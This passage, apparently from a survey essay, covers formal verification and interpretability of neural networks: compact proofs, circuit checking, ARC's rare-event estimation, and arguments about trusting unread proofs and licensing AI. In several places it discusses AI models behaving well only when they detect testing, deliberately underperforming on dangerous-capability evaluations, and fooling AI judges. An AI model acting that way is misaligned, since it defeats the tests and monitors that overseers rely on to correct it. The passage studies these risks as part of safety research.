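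Knowing a little more about the model can improve a bound with the same amount of computation, as the gap between 34.9 and 70.2 per cent shows. Suppose two parts of a network add to a score, and both depend on whether a setting is A or B. The first part gives 10 under A and 0 under B. The second gives 0 or 1 under A and 10 or 11 under B. The total is never below 10. But if we add the minimum of each part separately, we get a bound of 0, because we have assumed B for the first part and A for the second. If we know that the second part depends mostly on the setting, we can add its average under each setting to the first part, which gives 10.5 either way. We then subtract 0.5, the most the second part can fall below its average, and get a bound of 10.

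The researchers also learned about the models from the proofs. In one variant, they replaced the direct path with its average and found that the guarantee barely changed, so that path can hardly depend on the last number. They never found a computationally efficient way to bound the copying step, and they lacked a detailed account of how the weights carry it out. The guarantees tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation better, even when the proofs were equally long.

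### How small errors add up

A trained network never matches its explanation exactly, so a proof has to account for the difference. In these models, the attention table is the product of four matrices. Replacing the table with a simple pattern causes only a small error. But when the researchers simplified the four matrices separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

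Many of the errors cancel out. If we add 100 errors of size 1 with random signs, the total is typically about 10, but a proof that can't show the signs are random has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, this problem would remain even if people understood every pattern in a network.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) illustrates how the problem gets worse with depth. If a layer can multiply an incoming error by up to K, the error after that layer is at most K times the previous error plus any error the layer adds. With K = 2 and 0.01 added at each layer, the upper bound after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times what a single layer adds.

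Another obstacle is that people have had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how, in principle, to derive a proof from a crosscoder, a second network that describes many layers of a model with one shared set of features. So far the guarantees are meaningful for individual layers of neurons but not for a whole model, even one with only 33 million weights. They are loose partly because several features act on the same neuron. The researchers penalised this during training, which raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 per cent and barely reduced the crosscoder's accuracy.

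### Testing an explanation by the proof it gives

Researchers have also used compact proofs to choose between rival explanations. In one case, two teams studied the same kind of small network, which learns to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that both teams' explanations seemed valid but contradicted each other, and recommend compact proofs as a promising way to compare explanations.

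*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third explanation and turned it into a proof. Its program builds an idealised network from the explanation, then calculates a limit on how far the real network can differ from it. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network, and no score in the real network differs by more than 2, the right answer must still lead by at least 1 in the real network.

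The guarantee is valid even if the explanation used to derive it is false, though a false explanation can make it weak. For rearrangements of five objects, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, in a third of the time brute force takes. The researchers couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, which is good evidence that those were incomplete. The new explanation also failed to guarantee that accuracy for more than half of the networks.

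In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip and colleagues found an explanation for a layer of neurons that earlier research had treated as a black box. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The layer has to turn one set of waves into waves of twice the frequency, and the researchers found that it does so by approximating an integral:

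∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle, k is one of a few frequencies, and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct remainder. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to a sum that approximates the area under the curve. Standard mathematical methods give an upper limit on the error of such sums, so the researchers could put a useful limit on the layer's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

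### Circuits that provably match the network

Verifiers can also check circuits. Researchers normally look for a circuit by testing whether part of a network behaves like the whole on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues found that circuits chosen this way can stop matching the network after a tiny change to the input.

A paired encoding avoids this. It places a copy of the circuit, with the parts outside the circuit fixed at constant values, beside the full network and feeds both the same input. The verifier treats the pair as a single network and searches the chosen range for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than a set amount. If none exists, the circuit matches the network to within that amount across the whole range.

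The constants are arbitrary, so a second version lets the parts outside the circuit take any values they could have on other inputs in the range, and requires the circuit to give nearly the same answer for all of those values. Hadad and colleagues tested both versions on standard image classifiers.

They also prove results about how small a circuit is, which turns out to have several meanings. In their example, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines six parts using XOR. XOR gives 1 if two values differ and 0 if they match, so any value combined with itself disappears. The parts are:

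- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network always outputs x₂. Here are four circuits that do the same:

| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
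| Cardinally minimal | No circuit with fewer parts works | v₁ |

We can't remove any single part of the locally minimal circuit, but we can remove v₂ and v₃ together. Stronger guarantees also take more computation. In a network with 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 10 calls to the verifier, while finding a locally minimal one can take on the order of a million, and each call requires solving a hard problem.

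The circuit v₁ reads x₂ directly, while v₂ and v₄ together recover it by cancelling x₁. So even a proof that covers every input doesn't single out one explanation.

### Why sampling misses rare failures

All of these proofs have to allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for an estimate of typical behaviour, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is trying to develop such estimates. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability and formal verification.

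The usual way to estimate how often a model fails is to run it on random inputs, which works badly for rare failures. If a model fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below one in a million, we need enough tests that a model failing at that rate would pass them all less than 5 per cent of the time:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3 million

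Limiting a model's failure rate to one in a billion by testing takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. Failure rates this low matter in practice, because a model that answered a billion requests a day and failed once in a million would fail a thousand times a day.

A failure that is rare in testing can also become common later. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes an imaginary model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in some newspaper articles to simulate 2032, but a capable model might detect other inconsistencies and infer that it was being tested.

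Hilton's proposal is less demanding than finding the exact trigger. Testers would randomise the details they can't get right, such as the president's name, so that a tiny fraction of the articles might be accurate enough to trigger the bad behaviour. An algorithm would then use the network's internals to estimate how often the behaviour would occur, even if it never occurred in a test.

### Explanations that only an algorithm can use

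The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects full explanations of neural networks to be too complicated for people to understand. Its paper *Competing with sampling* describes an explanation as a text in a formal language, which could be as long as the network's weights and just as unreadable. An algorithm would use this text to estimate something useful, such as the probability of a catastrophe, so no person would have to study it.

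These estimates come from heuristic arguments, which resemble proofs but can treat things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. If they are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas seeing the catastrophe happen once would take about 10¹⁸.

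Such an estimate can change when someone finds a better argument. If all three conditions have the same cause, they might always occur together. The true probability would then be one in a million, a trillion times the first estimate.

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It states that for every network design there is an estimation algorithm, and for every set of weights an explanation of about the same length as the weights, such that the algorithm can use the explanation to:

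- finish in about the time it takes to run the network N times;
- achieve a squared error no larger than σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of the network's output;
- work "mechanistically", by reasoning from the network's structure.

The first two conditions match what random sampling achieves with N inputs. For instance, if the output is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, σ² is 0.25, and 10,000 samples give a typical error of 0.005. The algorithm has to match sampling for every N. ARC expects that an algorithm that can do this on every network will do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

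The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. In ARC's full version, the algorithm must therefore answer a question chosen at random from a set so large that a short explanation can't list all the answers. Another version requires a method for finding the explanation during training, using an amount of computation similar to the training itself.

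The word "mechanistic" is harder to define. Suppose that a network takes inputs of n bits, that its known structure suggests an average output of 0, and that it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm changes the estimate only for the 100 tested inputs, so it gives an average of 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 for large n. This seems unreasonable if the network always outputs 1, but ARC replies that there must then be a reason, which the explanation should supply. The rule is meant to ensure that good behaviour on tested inputs is not enough to justify trusting a model on untested ones.

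### Predicting a random network without running it

ARC researchers showed that this can work for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies plain networks made of layers of neurons, without attention. The method uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running the network on any of them.

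The method passes a description of all the inputs through the network at once. Suppose a neuron's sum follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After ReLU, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. A second neuron, whose sum follows a bell curve with the same average but a standard deviation of 2, has an average output of about 0.8. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies the first output by 3 and subtracts the second, its average sum is about 3 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.4.

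To continue, the method must also track how much the sums vary, how they vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve. Statisticians call these quantities cumulants. Tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. Wide layers help because each sum combines many small contributions, which brings it closer to a bell curve.

The researchers proved that, for networks of a fixed depth with n neurons per layer, the method can match sampling's accuracy with about n times less computation if n is large and the permitted error is small. The proof covers neurons that use polynomials, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the method started to do worse than sampling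 when it tracked the most cumulants.

The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, and limited the computation to about what it takes to run the network 5,695 times. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the typical error was under 30 per cent of the true probability. Sampling would need about 6 million runs to be as accurate.

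These savings are in arithmetic operations. The current software often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers made little effort to optimise it. They also trained one small network to imitate another using only their estimates, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### Objections to estimating without sampling

The most obvious limitation is that the result covers networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, with the harder step still to be done. Training can make unusual, high-order patterns important, and the present method leaves them out. An explanation would have to identify these patterns and be updated as training changes the weights.

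*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning learned structure into an explanation. It adds that continued failure to find such an example would be "a huge red flag". *Returning to ARC*, a post by the organisation's executive director, calls the programme "an ambitious bet".

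Early experiments with trained language models also favoured a method that doesn't need an explanation of the network. Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested several ways of estimating the probability of rare events in small transformers with one to four layers. The events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their best method that used the model's internal activity beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better still. Importance sampling chooses inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for having done so. If it makes some inputs 1,000 times more common, for example, each counts for a thousandth as much. However, it needs inputs that trigger the event, and these may be impossible to find in cases like the 2032 model.

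Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does when run. If a network's weights could hide a mechanism this way, even an ideal method for reading the weights would fail to find it. ARC therefore wants to follow training as it happens and record each new structure as it forms. This might work for a developer, but not for someone who downloaded a finished model without a record of its training.

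The estimates also lack the main safeguard of a compact proof, which is that a bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee. A bad explanation can make a heuristic estimate much too low, as in the example of the three conditions. ARC doesn't require its algorithm to check the explanation, partly because some facts about how training selected the weights may have no short proof, and partly because checking could multiply the running time by the number of weights. The version for trained networks would guarantee accuracy only on average over the randomness of training, so the estimate for any particular model could still be badly wrong.

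Even a perfect estimator would need a definition of catastrophe and a description of the inputs people will send. ARC plans to have other AI systems judge whether an output is catastrophic, but a more capable model might fool them, and the estimator would then count the harmful output as safe. The researchers accept that they will have to learn what real inputs look like from samples. They argue that this is less risky than sampling a model's behaviour, because training may have shaped the model to look good to people, and nothing has shaped the inputs that way.

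## When is it reasonable to rely on a check without understanding?

People would have to rely on the Alignment Research Center's explanations without reading them. Mathematicians have faced a similar problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Their proof relied partly on a computer to check far more cases than a person could check by hand.

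### Proofs too long to survey

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko gave the best-known analysis of that proof in 1979. The argument goes like this:

1. In the traditional sense, a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it works.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof.
3. People who accept the theorem therefore rely partly on evidence that the computer worked properly.

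Tymoczko concluded that mathematics now had an empirical element, not that the theorem was doubtful, as Fukui recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026). To show what had changed, Tymoczko imagined Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, stops writing proofs and just announces results. The other Martians accept "Simon says" as a proof. Accepting a computer's result has the same form, although we have better grounds for trusting computers.

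Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a similar point about Lean in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Like Descartes, he thinks we should accept a claim only after trying hard to doubt it. For example, trying and failing to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points convinces you that it can cross at no more than two. Lean automates this doubting, but someone who sees only the certificate hasn't done any of it themselves. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority".

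This is true, but mathematicians normally follow a less strict standard. Thurston (1994), in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, describes learning as a student that people cite theorems without necessarily reading the papers that prove them. If relying on authority rules out knowledge, mathematicians know very little of their own subject. A more useful question is which authorities deserve trust. The Martians can't check Simon's announcements, but anyone with a large enough computer can rerun a Lean kernel, or give it false proofs to see whether it rejects them. When a science communicator joked that nobody could check the Riemann proof, sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, replied that the purpose of a system like Lean is to separate a result's validity from anyone's understanding of it.

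How good a check needs to be depends on how likely the claim was to be true beforehand. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a paper arguing that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. (In a magic square, all the rows, columns and diagonals have the same sum.) Claimed proofs of this almost always contain a mistake, so the reviewer didn't look for one and suggested writing the proof in Lean. Doing so showed Fukui that the argument depended on an unproved claim. Fukui had shown that certain formulas aren't perfect squares, but the proof required that their values are never square. For instance, the formula t² + 1 isn't a perfect square, but when t is 0 it equals 1, which is a square.

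Suppose that one in 1,000 claimed solutions to a famous problem is right. If a referee approves every correct proof and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, an approved proof has only about a 1 per cent chance of being right. If a checker accepts every correct proof and one in a million wrong ones, an accepted proof has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. These figures are invented, and the checker's error rate assumes that nobody is searching for bugs in it, but they show why it can be reasonable to trust a machine's check of a proof nobody has read and to doubt a careful referee's approval.

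### What an unread proof leaves out

Thurston thought the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the theorem. People wanted to understand why it was true. Similarly, someone who prints a table of the first 10,000 primes may find that they wanted understanding rather than the table. On this view, mathematicians aim at human understanding, which a proof that nobody can follow doesn't provide.

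This is a good argument about what mathematics is for, but it gives an engineer no reason to avoid using the theorem. Hales, whose own proof of the Kepler conjecture relied heavily on computers, most values the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization", and a proof can provide both even if no one has read it.

Understanding has practical uses too. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a machine producing an opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true, but would still have had to discover the ideas that made the real proof important. Fukui calls this kind of gap an "understanding debt". Until somebody understands why the Riemann proof works, nobody can apply its method to other problems.

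Hard-to-read proofs may drive people away from a subject. Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His papers assumed background that few readers had. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field, although many interesting questions remained. Thurston blamed the difficulty of the papers, but also people's desire for personal understanding and credit, not just answers. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that large numbers of correct but unreadable proofs could slow mathematics down.

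Thurston also argued that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, not because they check formal arguments. That argument was more convincing when formal proofs of major theorems were not yet feasible. Even then, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn warned in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician of Thurston's ability should be careful about generalising to what others need. Critical thinking also misses errors. Fukui describes how Vladimir Voevodsky found that a key lemma in one of his own papers had been wrong for years. He said this happened because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

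### Does belief need readers?

Computer scientists had a similar dispute about programs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read its proof, discussed it and used it. They said nobody does this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull, so such proofs can't play the role in computing that proofs play in mathematics. They added that real programs keep changing and are hard to specify. The paper is still controversial. Lipton recounts in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose it for a book of classic papers, one of Lewis's colleagues objected that it overreached.

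Their account of how people came to believe theorems is largely right, but their conclusion follows only if the social process is the only possible source of confidence. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, agree that proving and programming are social activities, but argue that formal verification is compatible with this. Fukui thinks the social process now happens at different stages. For the Riemann hypothesis, people scrutinised the formal statement before the proof existed, and dozens of them reran the checks afterwards. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends dividing the work of overseeing AI in this way, with people checking the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system checking the long, mechanical part.

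DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, defend the 1979 thesis against OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers. Their most persuasive argument is that AI has made proofs easier to produce but mathematicians have no more time to read them, so OpenAI should present one interesting result at a conference and answer questions about it. The lack of time is a good reason not to expect mathematicians to read everything, but it isn't a reason to distrust automatic checks, which save readers' time.

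Their case against the checks themselves is weaker:

- They predict that, for truly interesting theorems, formal provers "will always report FAILED". Two days later, Alpöge released the Riemann proof.
- They think that anyone who accepts a Lean proof must trust the AI's reasoning. But the kernel checks the finished proof however the AI found it.
- They treat OpenAI's withdrawal of some papers as a sign that the whole process is fragile. But according to the Xena Project, the three papers retracted for a sign error had no Lean code.

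They also argue that checking never ends, because someone who trusts the kernel must also trust the compiler, the operating system and so on. That is true, but human referees would need checking too. A check can be useful without being certain, as long as it is more reliable than what it replaces. Their more serious worry is that a false result in a shared library would let people "prove" anything, and many other proofs might already depend on it. Rerunning a corrected kernel on the whole library would expose proofs that relied on a known bug, but not those that relied on a bug nobody has found.

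In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection. A proof is about an abstract program, but the program runs on a physical machine, which can overheat or have a faulty chip, so no proof can guarantee what the machine will do. Several computer scientists replied angrily that nobody in the field had claimed otherwise. Fetzer's argument is valid, but it only shows that every such guarantee assumes working hardware. The argument applies to Lean's kernel too, and this is much the same empirical element that Tymoczko noticed. Mathematicians can guard against hardware faults by rerunning a proof on other machines, since a random fault is unlikely to happen twice. But a patient with a pacemaker depends on one device, so engineers have to test the device as well as the program.

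### Trusting an opaque process

In 2009, Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to justifying its results. It is essentially opaque if human limits make that knowledge impossible. Most large scientific simulations are essentially opaque, which seems to imply that nobody is justified in believing their results.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reject that conclusion. They argue that a belief can be justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives mostly true results, and that a simulation can be such a process. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine makes you a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but a lucky good cup from a bad machine gives you little reason to expect another.

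They describe four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Tests show that the software solves its equations correctly and that the results match observations.
- Models built in different ways give the same result.
- Similar simulations have a good record.
- Experts judge the simulation to be sound.

Scientists also need reasons to trust this evidence. A simulation that depends on random numbers, for example, may be worthless if its random-number generator is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

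Their account works well for many simulations but only partly applies to AI. The people who build a weather model choose its equations, so they can check whether the software solves them. Nobody wrote down the function that a language model was supposed to learn, so part of the strongest kind of evidence is missing. An AI system's track record is also harder to use. An espresso machine does the same job every day, but people keep giving AI systems new kinds of tasks, and it isn't obvious which past cases are similar enough to count.

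### Should checks be enough to license an AI system?

The 2026 position paper *The Open-Box Fallacy* argues that regulators shouldn't make understanding a model's internals the deciding condition for its use. Models are good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar. In one experiment, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on a complex management problem, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Regulators should therefore approve models for particular uses rather than in general. The paper also cites a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well hazards could be detected from a model's internal activity and from its output, which matters because information inside a model doesn't help patients if the model fails to act on it.

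The paper proposes six requirements: a defined domain, outputs that somebody can check, monitoring after release, a responsible party, a way for people to appeal, and a plan for withdrawing approval. Each scores 1 if met and 0 if not, and the lowest score decides. A system that meets five of the six therefore scores 0 and can't be approved, though its average would be 83 per cent. This rule is sensible because excellent monitoring is no use if nobody has the authority to switch the system off. Current practice falls well short of these requirements. In one review, only 9 per cent of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release.

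Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that people need to know how a system's parts work together as a whole to ensure it is safe. They reason that a safe system must behave acceptably on new inputs, and there are too many possible inputs to test. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP could classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary tests hadn't predicted this kind of mistake, which would be dangerous in a weapons scanner. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable.

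The example shows that looking inside a model can suggest what to test. It doesn't show that anyone needs to understand the whole model, since a few neurons were enough to explain this mistake, and anyone who suspected the problem could have tested for it with an apple and a sticker. But it does expose a weakness in the six requirements. They measure how much of a system's use is inside the approved domain, but a model may treat two inputs very differently even when people would put them in the same category. An apple with a label on it is still fruit, so it would fall inside almost any domain a regulator wrote for a fruit classifier.

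The two positions are closer than they first appear. *The Open-Box Fallacy* counts a model's internals as one useful source of evidence, but an unnecessary one where people can check the outputs independently. Kästner and Crook accept that low-stakes systems need less explanation. The hard cases are those where nobody can check an output before it does harm. In those cases, monitoring works only if the early failures are noticeable and small enough to tolerate. If the first failure could be a catastrophe, withdrawing approval afterwards would not help, and Kästner and Crook have the stronger case. Nobody can yet explain a leading model as a whole, so their requirement would rule out using one for such work, which may be the right answer.

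Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, has described how verification and transparency support each other. Each verification settles whether a system has one stated property. Transparency gives the user something, such as readable source code, that helps answer many questions, including ones they hadn't thought of. Transparency makes verification easier, and proving many properties gradually gives people a picture of the system.

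Some checks also help people understand what is being checked. Types in a programming language prevent certain mistakes and show a reader what each function works on. But a compiler that checks types also rejects some harmless programs. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and, if it finds one, try to divide one piece of text by another. If the hypothesis is true, the program will never reach the faulty step, but the compiler will still reject it. AI developers could make a similar tradeoff by choosing designs that are less flexible but easier to check and understand.

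### How far does the comparison with experts go?

Hospitals don't need a theory of how surgeons' brains work to let them operate. *The Open-Box Fallacy* uses this example to argue that society already knows how to govern opaque experts, through exams, supervision, liability and the power to revoke a licence. This argument is a good reply to the view that opacity always rules out trust. But these arrangements depend on facts about people, not all of which are true of AI.

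A surgeon's exam can cover only a small sample of what a surgeon needs to know. It works because surgeons are human, and examiners know which human abilities go together. For example, somebody who can repair a heart valve can almost certainly count the swabs. Models don't follow this pattern, and the position paper cites a study in which they could recognise letters but not count them reliably. Passing an exam is therefore weaker evidence of what a model will do on questions the exam left out. Mechanistic explanations could partly make up for this by showing which of a model's abilities depend on the same parts.

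Liability gives surgeons a reason to be careful even when nobody is watching, because they can lose their savings and their licence. A model has neither, so liability affects it only indirectly. Courts can hold the hospital or the developer responsible, which gives those organisations a reason to test and monitor the model, but they can only prevent failures they know how to detect.

People also rely on a surgeon's good intentions and integrity. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, leaves both out of its account of trust because an AI system is a tool and not a moral agent. In Shen's view, only the system's ability and predictability matter, and being able to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient for judging them. Shen considers interpretability neither necessary nor sufficient, but accepts that it can help when data are scarce or users can't state exactly what they want.

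This dismisses integrity too quickly, because even if a model has no morals, users need to know whether it will behave the same way outside a test. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test transcripts from real ones, where guessing would score 0.5 and people scored 0.92. Other researchers have trained models to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities. A model could respond to the differences between test inputs and real ones, even though, as Shen points out, it always returns the same output when given the same input and random seed.

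Of the reasons for trusting a person's work, a track record carries over best to AI models, and a model can build one much faster than a person. A surgeon who does 300 operations a year would need ten years without a serious error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their error rate is below one in 1,000. A thousand copies of a surgical AI, each working at the same pace, could show this in about four days. Examiners can also give a model the same case again with one detail changed, which they can't do with a surgeon who remembers the first attempt.

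But the record applies only to that version of the model and that mix of cases, and its copies share any blind spots it has. A patient whose surgeon misjudges a rare condition can get a second opinion, but another copy of the model would probably repeat the mistake. The comparison with experts therefore supports licensing AI for narrow jobs where mistakes soon become obvious. It is a much weaker reason to let a model work alone on unfamiliar problems, where people would trust a surgeon largely for being human and honest.
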